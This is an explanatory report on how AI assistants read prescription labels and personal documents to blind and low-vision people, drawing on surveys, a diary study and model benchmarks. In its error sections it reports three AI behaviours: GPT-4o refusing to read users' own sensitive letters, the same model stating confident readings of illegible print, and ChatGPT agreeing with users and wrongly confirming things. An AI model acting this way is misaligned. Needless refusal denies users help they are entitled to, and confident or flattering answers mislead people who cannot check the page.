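# How AI assistants read medication labels and personal documents to blind people

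## What do blind people ask an AI to read, and how does it work?

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people, who cannot see well enough to read ordinary print reliably or cannot see at all, can photograph a printed page with a phone and have an AI read it aloud. Apps that describe or read what the camera captures, such as Be My AI, Microsoft's Seeing AI and Envision, are called visual interpretation apps. General assistants such as Google's Gemini can do this too. Most newer tools use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Older ones relied on optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts the letters in an image into text without interpreting them.

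Blind people ask AI assistants to read many things, from soup tins to tax papers. Prescription labels, bills, official letters and identity documents are harder cases, because one wrong digit can cause harm and the person asking cannot check it by looking at the page.

### What people ask for

The largest recent survey comes from the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), which surveyed 1,735 US adults, 368 of them blind or low-vision (BLV), between 1 July and 15 October 2025 (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Quagmire*). *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) examines how the 622 respondents who used AI to turn pictures into text used it. Of the 290 BLV people in that group, 93% used it to read text, 78% to describe photos, 78% to describe scenes, and 76% to work out details such as what is in a can. About half of the BLV users (51%) used these tools at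 least once a day. Among sighted users, 60% used them to read text and 9% used them daily.

AFB surveyed only people who already used AI at least occasionally, so the 93% cannot be generalized to all BLV Americans. The full sample was also well educated (72% held at least a bachelor's degree) and mostly employed, and only about one respondent in ten was 66 or older, although sight loss is most common in old age. All answers were self-reported, so the survey could not capture misreadings that respondents didn't notice, which is a serious gap when they cannot see the page. AFB also defined AI broadly enough to include any automated tool that reads text, so the figures combine results for OCR apps and vision-language models.

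The survey counts kinds of use but does not list the questions people ask. Other sources give examples. *Apps that make a difference*, a guide from the British sight-loss charity Sight Support West, suggests asking Gemini "Is this letter asking me to do anything?" or having it read product instructions. Google's Android site offers Lookout, an older camera app, for sorting mail. In a diary study at Cornell University, participants wanted to know how many grams of sugar a serving contained, what a medicine was and what dose to take, and what their correspondence and tax documents said.

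### One request, from photo to spoken answer

The Cornell study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, also describes how its app works in enough detail to follow a single request through it. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) built VisionPal, an app modeled on Seeing AI, to record how people used it. Suppose a user of such an app is holding a pharmacy bottle of metformin, a diabetes drug. The label gives the patient's name, a strength of 500 mg and the direction to take one tablet twice a day with food.

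The first obstacle is taking a usable photo. SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, points out that a blind user does not know whether the label is in the frame, whether the phone is too close, or whether the camera is pointing at the ceiling. Round bottles are harder because the label wraps around them and the directions may be on the far side. One totally blind respondent to the AFB survey asked for cues to move the camera left or right, and for the phone's flashlight to turn on automatically. VisionPal gave no such guidance, and two of its users said they would have liked a warning when a receipt was upside down.

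VisionPal then sends the photo to GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, with an instruction, which the user never hears, to describe it in one sentence that is useful to a BLV person and leaves out anything they would find obvious. For the metformin bottle, the output might be that the image shows a prescription bottle of metformin tablets, probably without the strength or dose. Gonzalez Penuela and her colleagues kept this first description short because they wanted participants to ask for what they needed. One woman compared this to "pulling teeth" and said that other apps gave her more with less prompting.

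The user then types or dictates a second question, "What strength are these, and how many do I take?" The app sends the model this question with the photo and the whole conversation so far, because the model keeps nothing between calls. GPT-4o's reply appears as text in the chat, and the phone's screen reader (software that speaks whatever is on the screen) reads it aloud in the same voice whether a number such as "500" is correct or not.

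Participants asked a follow-up question in 375 of 551 uses, or 68%. They tended to do so when the description had left out a detail or when they wanted the printed words and numbers read verbatim. Many were reluctant to ask in public, where dictating a question felt slow and awkward. The researchers found no invented detail in about 92% of the initial descriptions, but the follow-up answers, which contain the doses and amounts due, were much less reliable.

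### Recognising characters and generating text

An OCR program would find the regions in the photo of the metformin bottle that look like lines of text, straighten them, match the shapes to characters and then output the text. It does not connect "metformin" with diabetes, and it cannot determine whether "twice a day" is a dose or a delivery schedule. It returns roughly what was on the label, in the order it found the lines: pharmacy address, prescription number, name, drug, refills. The listener has to pick out the relevant field (one item on a label or document, such as the strength or the amount due).

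When OCR fails, listeners can often tell, because words are missing or the speech turns to gibberish. OCR is known to work poorly on curved surfaces. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier test by Granquist and colleagues of Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable camera that reads text aloud. In that test, the devices identified every word on flat printed matter such as magazines, but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

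A vision-language model works differently. In the usual design, one part of the model cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The model processes these together with the words of the question, and then produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the image, the question and the part of the answer already written. For an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, that comes to

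p(answer | image, question) = p(y₁ | image, question) × p(y₂ | image, question, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | image, question, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

The model picks a likely token, adds it to the answer and repeats. It doesn't copy characters directly off the label. If the "500" is sharp in the photo, "500" will usually be by far the most likely token. If glare covers the first digit, the answer depends more on what the model learned about metformin labels in training. Metformin also comes in 850 mg and 1,000 mg tablets, and any of these doses would sound normal to the listener. Output that states something the image gives no evidence for is usually called a hallucination.

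The same mechanism makes these models useful. OCR can only read a letter aloud from the letterhead down, so it cannot answer the charity's question about whether the letter requires action. A vision-language model can give the deadline, explain what a co-payment is, translate the page, or skip the marketing insert. But a summary leaves fields out, and the listener does not learn which ones. Participants in the Cornell study complained that VisionPal read some labels in full and summarised others for no apparent reason.

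Many OCR programs also use a dictionary or a small language model to settle doubtful letters, and any OCR program can misread an 8 as a 3 without any sign of the error in the text. But OCR programs commonly attach a confidence score to each word, which an app could pass on to the user. A chat reply normally has no such score. The model may write "probably", but it generates that word the same way it generates the rest of the sentence.

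### From sighted readers to live assistants

Sighted people did this reading before AI assistants could, and many still do. Family and friends are the obvious choice, but not everyone wants to show a relative a bank statement or a diagnosis. VizWiz, a 2010 research system, let blind people send a photo and a recorded question to sighted volunteers, but the answers often came late and each photo allowed only one question. Live video services removed the delay. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes Be My Eyes, which connects callers with untrained volunteers, from Aira, which connects them with trained professionals. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 10,022 Aira calls and found that reading was among the everyday tasks.

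Seeing AI and TapTapSee could already recognise objects and read text without a human helper. The larger change came on 25 September 2023, when Be My Eyes released Be My AI, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Xie and colleagues describe it as the first publicly available system of its type designed for people with visual impairments. The 14 users they interviewed opened it between once a week and several times a day. Some said they had to steer it, because it first described the scene in general and gave the detail they wanted only when they asked again.

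Services with human agents still operate alongside AI. Aira has built AI models with Google DeepMind but plans to keep all of its few hundred human agents, according to Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026). Its chief executive said that counting the stairs left in a staircase is still too hard for the software.

General assistants have begun to offer similar features. Google first added Gemini to TalkBack, Android's screen reader, to describe images that had no caption. In 2025, Google's *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more* announced that users could also ask questions about the images. Gemini Live, the spoken version of the assistant, has accepted a live camera feed since spring 2025. Sight Support West warned that a user generally needs some remaining vision to find the button that opens it and to aim the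 camera.

Guided Vision, which Google launched in Gemini Live on 1 October 2026, partly solves both problems. A user can start it with a shortcut, such as holding both volume keys, and Gemini then helps them frame the shot by telling them to pan right, tilt down or step back. Digital Trends' *Guided Vision brings Gemini real-time visual assistance for accessibility* reports that Google trained the feature with Aira on tens of thousands of hours of visual interpretation, and that more than 1,000 of Aira's testers tried it. Spoken framing could help someone holding a curved pill bottle in one hand more than a more capable model would, but this is unknown because Google published no accuracy figures at the launch, as ETV Bharat's *गाइडेड व्हिजन* (2026) noted. The examples in the launch coverage are nutrition labels, washing-machine dials and menus, not prescriptions.

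Apple builds similar features into the iPhone. VoiceOver, the phone's screen reader, offers AI descriptions of images. In 2025, Apple added Live Recognition to the iPhone and the Vision Pro headset, and Digital Trends presents Guided Vision as a response to that feature. On iPhones that support Apple Intelligence, a user can also press the Action button and ask about whatever is in the viewfinder.

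These tools differ in where they process the picture, which matters more for a bill than for a spice jar. Guided Vision sends the camera image to Google. According to SMARTmania, the transcript of the conversation then contains whatever Gemini read aloud, including an amount due or a diagnosis, and human reviewers may read some transcripts. Users can turn off activity saving, but Google still keeps the conversation for up to 72 hours. On-device processing avoids this because the phone reads the image without sending it to a company's servers. Envision (2026) announced in April that it could run scene description and question answering on the phone itself, with the chip designer Arm and Google's Gemma 4 model. This is the company's own account, and it does not show how well a model small enough for a phone reads a label.

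### The Cornell diary study

Much of the detailed evidence on how such readings turn out comes from the VisionPal study. Twenty blind or low-vision people used the app for two weeks each between October and December 2024. They were 19 to 75 years old, and all but two lived in the United States. Thirteen described themselves as blind and seven as having low vision. Each use produced a diary entry with the photo, the app's opening description and any conversation, usually followed by a six-question survey on satisfaction, trust and purpose. The researchers collected 551 entries, 105 of them without a completed survey.

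This method has a great advantage over AFB's because the researchers could check each description and answer against the photo, and so count errors that the participants never noticed. They also sorted the 626 follow-up questions by whether the photo showed enough to answer them, and judged the accuracy of the replies only for the 549 where it did. If a label was too blurred for anyone to read the dose, the researchers did not count the reply as a misreading.

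Extracting text was the most common type of question, accounting for 156 of the 549. Reading text, numbers or graphics was the stated goal of about 14% of entries, second to identifying things. This figure isn't directly comparable with AFB's 93%, because AFB asked whether people ever read text with AI, while the diaries recorded the main purpose of each use. The researchers classed 91 of the 551 entries (16.5%) as holding sensitive content, which includes people's faces as well as medical information, financial information and personal details, so the number is not a count of private documents.

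The sample was small, and every participant had used Seeing AI or Be My AI before. One organisation, the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired in San Francisco, helped recruit them. Each participant contributed between five and 62 entries. They knew that the researchers would see their photos, so they may have avoided photographing some letters, and they travelled more than usual because of the holiday season. The researchers also told them not to rely on the AI alone for critical decisions. Participants still asked it about medicines and dosages, but the study cannot show what they would have done with the answers outside it.

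VisionPal ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old, and its error rates apply only to that version. The researchers called the model directly and added no restrictions of their own, so when VisionPal declined to read someone's letter, the refusal came from OpenAI's model or service, not from a rule set by an app maker.

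## How often do assistants misread labels and documents, and why?

In the Cornell diary study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues counted 156 requests for GPT-4o to extract text from photos that showed enough to answer the request. The model answered 64 (41%) correctly or partly correctly, and another 54 answers (34.6%) contained something false. In 28 cases (17.9%), it said it could not or would not give the information. The other 10 requests got no usable reply because the model ignored the question or the call to OpenAI's service failed.

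When participants did get an answer, it contained false information more often than the 34.6% suggests, in 54 of 118 cases (46%). The other 64 answers stated nothing false, but some were incomplete. The researchers called these partly correct, a category that would include a reply that gave the dose but left out "with food".

The errors were mostly small and hard to notice, such as a wrong address, cooking time or portion size. For medicines, the researchers give the example of confusing 100 mg with 200 mg.

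GPT-4o's opening descriptions of the same participants' photos look far better. The researchers found no invented detail in 505 of them (91.8%), one in 41, and two or more in 4. Part of the gap is probably because the model chooses what to include in a description. It can mention the bottle and skip the small print, and the scoring did not penalise omissions. When a participant asks for the dose, the model has to give one. The model also did better on other kinds of question than on reading, correctly answering 77% of those about visual features such as colour and 68% of those that asked it to confirm something.

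These counts exclude the 77 questions whose photos were too poor to answer from. The researchers report that when text was unreadable, GPT-4o gave confident-sounding answers instead of abstaining. Most of the 28 abstentions occurred because the model treated the subject of the text as sensitive. Whether the model answered or abstained therefore told the participant little about whether the print was legible.

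The estimate is rough because it comes from 156 requests. If the requests were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of false answers would be about 27% to 42%. The real uncertainty is larger because a few participants asked many of the questions.

Participants' ratings are a poor guide to these errors. On average, participants rated the app 4.13 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.76 for trust. Low trust ratings typically followed mistakes that people could catch immediately by acting on the answer or asking someone nearby, but few people can check a dose in those ways.

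### Clean photos and flawed photos

The diary study shows how often reading failed, but not whether the photo or the model was at fault. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Irvine, tried to separate the two causes in *It's trained by non-disabled people*. They tested four models on 1,859 product photos that blind people had taken and sent to VizWiz, the question-answering service staffed by sighted people. Two were commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other two, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute's Molmo 72B, are open models that anyone with the hardware can run privately.

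The researchers discarded photos that most crowdworkers could not describe and sorted the rest into 729 clean photos and 1,130 with a flaw such as blur, bad framing or rotation. They recorded each product's type, brand and variety, such as soup, Campbell's, tomato. A caption counted as correct only if it gave all of these details and made up nothing serious. Four researchers graded all 7,436 captions by hand, because automatic scoring tends to pass captions that resemble the right answer but get the crucial word wrong.

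| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any flaw | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Photos with several flaws were more common than photos with one, so the bottom row is not a rare worst case.

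Garg and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each feature of a photo changes the odds of a correct caption (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) when the other features stay the same. Across the four models, blur cut the odds by 88%, bad framing by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%. A strong model's accuracy falls much less than its odds. The regression estimates GPT-4.1's odds on a clean photo at about 38 to 1, or a 97% chance of a correct caption. Blur alone lowers the odds to about 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

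A second flaw usually did less damage than the first, perhaps because little of the photo was still readable. GPT-4.1 and Llama did worst with blurred photos, Gemini with badly framed ones, and Molmo with rotated ones. An app maker who switches models may therefore change which photos fail as well as how many.

Surprisingly, rounded labels made no significant difference. On clean photos, GPT-4.1 named 98.8% of products with only a rounded label and 98.3% of those with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text. Large panels of text, such as nutrition tables and back-of-box directions, cut the odds of naming a product correctly by 43.5% across the four models. But when bad framing left the logo out of view, the text on a panel could help identify the product.

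The researchers suspect that the models give too much weight to whatever words they can make out. Molmo labelled a carton of O Organics almond milk "Horizon Organic", a brand with a completely different design, apparently because it had read the word "organics". Only 9 clean and 40 flawed photos showed a rounded label covered in text, the combination closest to a pharmacy bottle. GPT-4.1 did no worse on these, but 49 photos are too few to support a firm conclusion.

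Naming a product is also easier than reading its label, because the name is normally in the largest type on the package, while a dose or an expiry date is in some of the smallest. Garg and colleagues excluded printed papers, so their results do not cover letters or bills. BLV people had told them that they wanted expiry dates and ingredient lists, but the researchers could not reliably record either from the photos. Their 98.5% therefore does not show how often GPT-4.1 reads a prescription label correctly, even from a perfect photo.

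*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary use because it tested models on blind people's own photos and questions, taken from the VizWiz dataset. Nine open models scored between 40% and 76% in English. The two best, PaliGemma and MiniCPM-V-2.6, had VizWiz questions in their training data, and none of the others scored above about 65%. When the researchers translated 500 of the questions into 34 other languages, the scores fell to between 17% and 45%. In one example, a model gave a book's title correctly in English but replied to the same question in Greek that it could not be answered.

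Overlap with training data may affect the Irvine results too. The VizWiz photos are public, and OpenAI and Google don't disclose what they train on. If GPT-4.1 learned from some of these photos, its scores overstate how well it reads new ones.

All these models date from 2024 or 2025. The diary study's figures and the Irvine figures apply only to the versions tested, which for Irvine were GPT-4.1 as of April 2025 and its three competitors, and not to assistants in use in October 2026. Newer models probably misread less, but high scores on clean images would not be enough to show this for BLV users. GPT-4.1 beat Llama by 12 percentage points on clean photos and by 31 on flawed ones, so a test using only clean photos can miss most of the difference that matters to someone who cannot see the viewfinder.

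### Photographs of medicines

Medicine packages were hard to read from photos even before vision-language models. In *Challenges for Blind and Vision Impaired Users*, Davis, Xie and Gurari (2019) examined 265 photos of medicine packages from VizWiz. Two coders judged 46% of the photos legible. In 40% it was clear what the sender wanted to know, and 40% had little background clutter. Only 6% showed complete information.

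*Quality of images showing medication packaging from individuals with vision impairments* (Davis, Xie and Gurari, 2020), a later paper on the same number of photos, reports that 5% held enough information to answer the user's question definitively. The figure may be low partly because 134 of the photos came without a question. However, more than half were illegible to a sighted person. A better model cannot recover a dose that the photo doesn't show, but a conversational assistant can ask for another photo.

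*Evaluation and Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Vision Aids* (Granquist, Sun and colleagues, 2021), from the same period, is the source of the 13% figure for words read on curved surfaces. It compared Seeing AI with the OrCam MyEye 1, using seven visually impaired participants. The study counted words, whereas the Irvine group asked only for the product's identity, which helps explain why their results on rounded labels seem to conflict. A camera pointed at the front of a can captures the brand and flavour, so missing the text round the side doesn't affect the Irvine score. On a prescription bottle, that text may be the directions. The systems also belong to different generations, so some of the difference may be real progress.

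Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI tools in March 2025, and 45% said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label. One respondent said an AI tool had read out medicine names completely different from those on the packet.

The Irvine photos also include medicines. In one photo, a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, was blurred and rotated 90 degrees, with half of the "M" outside the frame, and all four models failed to name it. When a slight change of aim brought the whole "M" into view in a second photo, three of the four named it, even though the box was still blurred and rotated. A blind person can't easily tell whether part of the name is cut off.

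Assistants do much better with photos taken by sighted people. In *Assessing the ability of GPT-4o to visually recognize medications*, Bazzari and Bazzari (2024) showed GPT-4o 20 medicine packages on 6 July 2024 and asked what each one was for and how to use it. The model recognised all 20, and then four deliberately blurred photos as well. Its answers averaged 3.55 on a four-point scale for accuracy, precision and clarity. But the researchers had taken the photos themselves, and they had already shown the model two of the four blurred packages in sharp focus.

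The task also differed from reading a label, because GPT-4o can describe a drug's usual dose from its training once it has the name. On five of the packages (Combivent, Concor 5 Plus, Rennie, Spiriva and Vibrocil), the photographed side did not show the active ingredient, but the model named it anyway. Answering from training helps someone who wants to know what a medicine is, but it is a hazard for someone who wants to know what the pharmacist printed, because a correct usual dose may still differ from the one on the bottle.

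### From a poor photo to a wrong number

Curved labels are hard to read partly because letters look narrower toward the sides of the bottle. If the metformin bottle stands upright at some distance from the camera, a letter at angle θ from the middle of the visible side appears cos θ times its true width. At 60 degrees it appears half its true width, and at 90 degrees it vanishes. At best the photo shows half the circumference, and in a third of that half the letters appear less than half their true width. Turning the bottle and taking several photos helps, but then a person or software has to join the pieces in the right order.

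Blur removes the thin strokes and gaps that separate similar characters, and it can erase a decimal point, so that 2.5 mg is read as 25 mg. Large brand names are easier to read when blurred, which fits Garg and colleagues' observation that models often got the brand right and the variety wrong. Rotation also affected the fine print more than the logos.

Glare on plastic or foil can hide part of a line of text. With live video, an assistant can help the user reduce the glare before it reads the label. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) observed eight blind or visually impaired people using ChatGPT with live video. When one participant asked it to read a label, ChatGPT asked him to angle the object to reduce the glare. He said he wasn't sure how, so it told him to tilt the object away from the light, and then it read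 the label. The study was too small to provide an error rate. It also found that ChatGPT tended to agree with users and sometimes confirmed things wrongly, which could mislead someone who asks whether the picture has improved.

When a photo cuts off part of a label, the model fills in what is missing. In one Irvine photo, only parts of the words "Tide" and "PODS" were visible on a bag of detergent, and both GPT-4.1 and Gemini filled in the rest correctly. Another photo showed a blue 12-pack of Sprite Zero with the word "zero" visible but no brand name. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models called it Pepsi. Both the correct and incorrect answers came from completing a familiar pattern, and nothing in the captions distinguished them.

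GPT-4.1 correctly identified a blurred can of kidney beans from the supermarket brand Great Value. The can was white with a picture of red beans. Three other models gave wrong answers that fit a white can with something red on it: Llama said tomato soup, Molmo said turkey chili from a brand called Honeysuckle Hill, and Gemini said Dole sliced strawberries in syrup and described the Dole logo.

A model is often right to fill gaps in words. If glare hides one letter of "metf?rmin", only one drug fits, so a model that knows drug names can safely restore the letter. But if glare hides part of the metformin strength, the visible digits don't determine the missing ones, and for an account number the context doesn't help at all.

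Context can even outweigh what is visible. How probable a strength is, given the photo, depends on how well it matches the image and on how common it is in such a place:

p(strength | image) ∝ p(image | strength) × p(strength).

Suppose the bottle holds 850 mg tablets and the blurred print fits "850" three times as well as "500", but "500 mg" follows the word "metformin" six times as often as "850 mg" in the text the model learned from. Then 500 is twice as likely as 850, and the listener hears 500 mg. The numbers are invented, and a vision-language model does not carry out this calculation as a separate step, but its next-token probabilities do combine how well the print fits with how common the wording is. If this account is right, misreadings should cluster on unusual doses. This was not checked in either the diary study or the Irvine tests.

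*Unanswerable Questions About Images and Texts* (2020) describes an older version of the model's failure to say that text is unreadable. Most datasets of questions about images contained only questions answerable from the image, so systems trained on these datasets learned to always give an answer.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that newer training methods add to the problem. Developers train chat models to give the replies that human raters prefer, and people tend to dislike "I am unsure". This explanation fits the assistants' confident answers about unreadable print, but the diary study did not test it.

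Karamolegkou and colleagues included questions designed to test whether a model would guess at text it couldn't read, using videos recorded by blind and low-vision people. One question was "What does this parcel say?", and the correct reply was that the video did not show enough to tell. The model answered "Amazon". That is a sensible guess and might be true, but the person holding the parcel would assume the model had read it.

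### Eight fields on one label

Even a low error rate per item adds up over a whole label. Take eight fields on the metformin bottle: the patient's name, the drug, the strength, the directions, the quantity, the number of refills, the prescription number and the expiry date. Suppose that an assistant reads each field correctly 98% of the time and that the errors are independent. The chance that it reads all eight correctly is

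0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85.

If an assistant read each of eight items on a label correctly 98% of the time, and errors were independent, about one label in seven would contain at least one error. A person with five such bottles would have about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of hearing all five labels read correctly.

The 98% in this example is an assumption. It happens to be close to GPT-4.1's score for naming products in clean photos, but that score counts products, not fields. If the assistant read each field correctly 95% of the time, it would get 66% of labels entirely right, and at 90% it would get 43%. To read 99 labels in 100 without error, it would need to read each field correctly about 99.87% of the time.

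Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one patch of glare can hide both the strength and the directions. If all the errors fell on the same labels, 98% of labels would be entirely correct. If no label had more than one error, the figure would be 84%, so 85% is near the pessimistic end. But isolated errors are harder to notice, because seven correct fields make a wrong strength more believable to the listener.

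## What harm have misreadings caused?

In the AFB survey, 90 of the 622 people who used AI to turn pictures into text said it had made a mistake that hurt them. Hanuschock and Silverman reported that these were 61 of the 290 blind or low-vision users (21%) and 29 of the 332 sighted users (9%). If the respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gap would run from about 7 to 18 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Respondents answered between July and October 2025, and the results do not include which apps or models were involved.

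AFB asked about AI visual descriptions in general, so some of the 61 may have been thinking of a wrong description of a photo or a room rather than a misread label. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as being hurt.

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that BLV users report more harm because they can't check the picture themselves and may use AI more often for medical and financial information. But BLV users also use these tools far more often, about half of them daily. As a rough illustration, suppose a daily user makes 30 requests a month, a weekly user makes four, and everyone else makes one. BLV users would then make nearly four times as many requests as sighted users, yet they were only 2.4 times as likely to report harm. The survey therefore doesn't show that a single AI description is more likely to hurt a blind user than a sighted one. It doesn't rule this out either,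 because blind users probably miss more of the mistakes.

AI captions show a similar pattern. Among deaf and hard-of-hearing caption users in the same survey, 13 of 54 (24%) reported a harmful mistake, compared with 14 of 315 nondisabled users (4%). The deaf and hard-of-hearing users, too, used the tool more often and had less chance to check it against the original. Captions gave one user the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony, an error that an AI reading an official letter could also make.

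### Two mistakes that users caught

One AFB respondent used AI to read the package instructions on a tube of topical medicine. When they asked specifically for the directions, the AI told them to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The mistake was obvious because the medicine came in a tube. The respondent wrote that for now they would not use AI for such tasks and would always confirm with a human.

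Nobody has explained where those directions came from. They would be normal for a chewable tablet, so the model may have completed a familiar phrase instead of reading the print, as other models completed brand names in the Irvine tests. Or the photo may have included another package.

The other respondent used an AI tool to help read and complete tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. They wrote that its wrong information would have caused serious filing mistakes if they had not checked with a human. It is unclear whether the AI misread the form, as an OCR program also could, or gave bad advice about how to fill it in.

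A doubled dose is much harder to catch than an instruction about tablets when the user can feel that they're holding a tube. Suppose a metformin label says to take one tablet twice a day, and the assistant reads out "two tablets twice a day". Both are ordinary directions, and the bottle feels the same either way. The user might notice if they already knew the dose, or if a month's supply ran out after two weeks. If they felt ill, they might blame their diabetes or the drug itself rather than the dose.

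Surveys therefore tend to pick up absurd mistakes and miss plausible ones. Suppose that 10 of every 100 misread directions are absurd and 90 are plausible, and that users recognise 95% of the absurd ones but only 10% of the plausible ones. Users could then report 9 or 10 absurd mistakes and 9 plausible ones, so about half of the reports would concern absurd mistakes, and more than 80 of the 100 misreadings would go unreported. These numbers are invented, but most of the errors in the Cornell diary study were small and hard to notice. Silverman and colleagues also report that 32 experts on AI and disability, whom AFB had consulted, predicted that picture-describing AI could make mistakes its users would not notice.

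In the AFB survey, 59% of disabled users, most of whom were blind or had low vision, called the descriptions "mostly accurate", compared with 52% of nondisabled users, who could usually check them by looking. Disabled users may have given higher ratings because they didn't notice some errors, but they may also have chosen better tools or become better at using them.

### Medicine errors without a readable label

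Whether AI reading does more harm than good depends on what people do without it. *Challenges faced by blind patients using chronic medication at a tertiary hospital* (Poka, Chanyandura and Witika, 2022) reports a survey of 82 patients at an eye clinic in South Africa's Limpopo province in September and October 2017. All took long-term medicines, and 64 had some sight while 18 had none.

Of the 82 patients, 33% said they had taken a wrong dose at some point, 16% had taken the wrong medicine by mistake, and 44% did not know their correct dose. (The paper's table lists 37 people under wrong doses, but 55 answered no, which leaves 27, or 33%.) None named a reading app as a way of coping. Twenty relied on a caregiver, six used a pill organiser, separate storage places or tactile marks, and 56 had no particular method.

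The study had no sighted comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these errors happened because the patient couldn't read the label. Over half of the patients had no schooling beyond primary level, which could make printed directions difficult even for someone with good sight. A third had spilled liquid medicine and a third had been unable to open a container, problems that an AI would not solve even if it read every label perfectly.

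McCann, Jackson and colleagues (2012), in *Help needed in medication self-management for people with visual impairment*, compared people with impaired vision to people with good sight. All were aged 65 or over, lived in Northern Ireland and took at least two long-term oral medicines. Of those with impaired vision, 29% needed help managing their medicines, compared with 13% of those with good sight. Everyone in the visually impaired group had some usable vision, so the figure for blind people may be higher. These percentages don't measure errors, because someone who gets help may take every dose correctly.

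*Visual impairment and medication safety* (Giles, Panagioti and colleagues, 2021) states that visually impaired people are at greater risk of medication errors than other people. It lists possible reasons, including trouble telling containers and tablets apart and forgetting doses. The paper is a plan for a review, so it gives no error rates of its own.

More direct evidence comes from studies that gave people a label they could read. *Interventions to improve the safe and effective use of medicines* (Habibullah, AlHammoud and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies of tools for visually impaired patients. In one, Shetty and colleagues gave braille prescriptions to 100 braille readers at a hospital in India. The prescriptions included the drug name, dose, instructions, expiry date and major side effects. Errors in taking medicines fell from 46.2% to 5%, and the share of patients who took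 their medicines independently rose from 21% to 93%.

The Indian study did not control for other influences, such as any extra attention patients received along with the braille, so the braille may not account for the whole drop. Even so, the drop is large enough to suggest that unreadable instructions cause many errors. An AI assistant would probably prevent fewer errors than a correct braille copy, because it would misread some instructions.

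In another study in the review, Yang and colleagues tested an AI phone app with 68 glaucoma patients. The app recognises eye-drop bottles, shows the name in large type and reads it aloud. The odds of identifying a bottle correctly were 12 times as high with the app as without it. A patient who could identify half of the bottles unaided would therefore identify about 92% with the app. However, the app was a specialised tool rather than a general assistant, and it did not read the directions on the bottles.

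Even a reliable reading may not improve health by itself. ScripTalk reads prescription information aloud from a chip in the label, so it does not have to interpret a photo. In a retrospective study of 84 veterans with low vision and 16 controls, Spektor and colleagues found no significant reduction in hospitalisations from using ScripTalk alone. ScripTalk users with a pillbox averaged 1.46 hospitalisations, compared with 2.14 for those without one. People who organise their pills may differ in other ways, so the pillbox may not be the cause.

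Having a label read aloud can also reveal other people's mistakes. For *The Safety Gap* (2025), a British report from the Patient Safety Commissioner, the pharmacy researcher Margaret Watson held three online focus groups with 11 visually impaired people. One woman had been given the wrong medicine, which had a similar name and looked much like the right one. She realised this only when a member of the public remarked on the box's bright colours. An AI reading out the name on the box might well have revealed the error.

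Another participant did use an app this way when their insulin arrived in unfamiliar packaging. They had the app read the print, then asked a person to confirm it, and only the packaging had changed. A different participant needed 27 units of insulin in each of two injections but could not see the numbers on the pen. They tried counting its clicks but sometimes lost count, so they now turned the dial by feel and hoped the dose was right. Too much insulin can cause a coma or death, so this participant faced a serious risk even without AI.

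Unreadable letters can also cost people money. One man in the focus groups was fined because his prescription exemption certificate had expired. The reminder had come in a format he could not read.

An AI reading that replaces a guess may prevent errors even if it is sometimes wrong. But when people use one instead of calling the pharmacist, a wrong answer that sounds confident may cause an error that would not otherwise have happened. Someone who knows they don't know the dose can wait and ask, but someone who has just heard a plausible dose has little reason to. The South African patients' 33% and the AFB respondents' 21% don't show which effect is larger, because the first counts people who ever took a wrong dose and the second counts people who felt that an AI description had hurt them.

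### Documented injuries and the rate of harm

Hanuschock and Silverman describe no case in which a misread label or document led to a confirmed injury, missed payment or legal penalty. They say the harms ranged from legally harmful to medically dangerous, but both of their examples are near misses. They do not break down the reports from 61 blind and low-vision users by type or severity, so some users may have suffered injuries or losses.

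The studies in Habibullah and colleagues' review would not reveal such cases either, because none of them tested a general vision-language assistant. Court files, news reports or medication-incident databases might contain some. Even if they don't, that would be weak evidence of safety, because a doctor treating an overdose may record the drug and the amount without asking how the patient learned the dose. Similarly, a bank can't tell from a late payment alone whether the customer forgot the bill or heard the wrong due date.

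The 21% figure also does not give a rate of harm per reading. It counts people, not mistakes, and the survey report does not say how many readings each person had made. Suppose every reading carries the same independent chance h of a harmful mistake that the user notices. After N readings, the share of users who have noticed at least one is

1 − (1 − h)ᴺ.

If users had one reading a day, h would have to be about 1 in 1,550 for this share to reach 21% after a year. With one reading a week, h would have to be about 1 in 220. If users noticed only a tenth of the harmful mistakes, the true rates would be about ten times higher, or roughly 1 in 155 and 1 in 22. The survey result therefore fits rates from 1 in 1,550 to 1 in 22, which differ by a factor of about 70.

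Some self-reports may also overstate the harm, since a respondent can count a near miss as harm or blame the AI for their own mistake. But the survey would have missed anyone who stopped using AI after a bad misreading.

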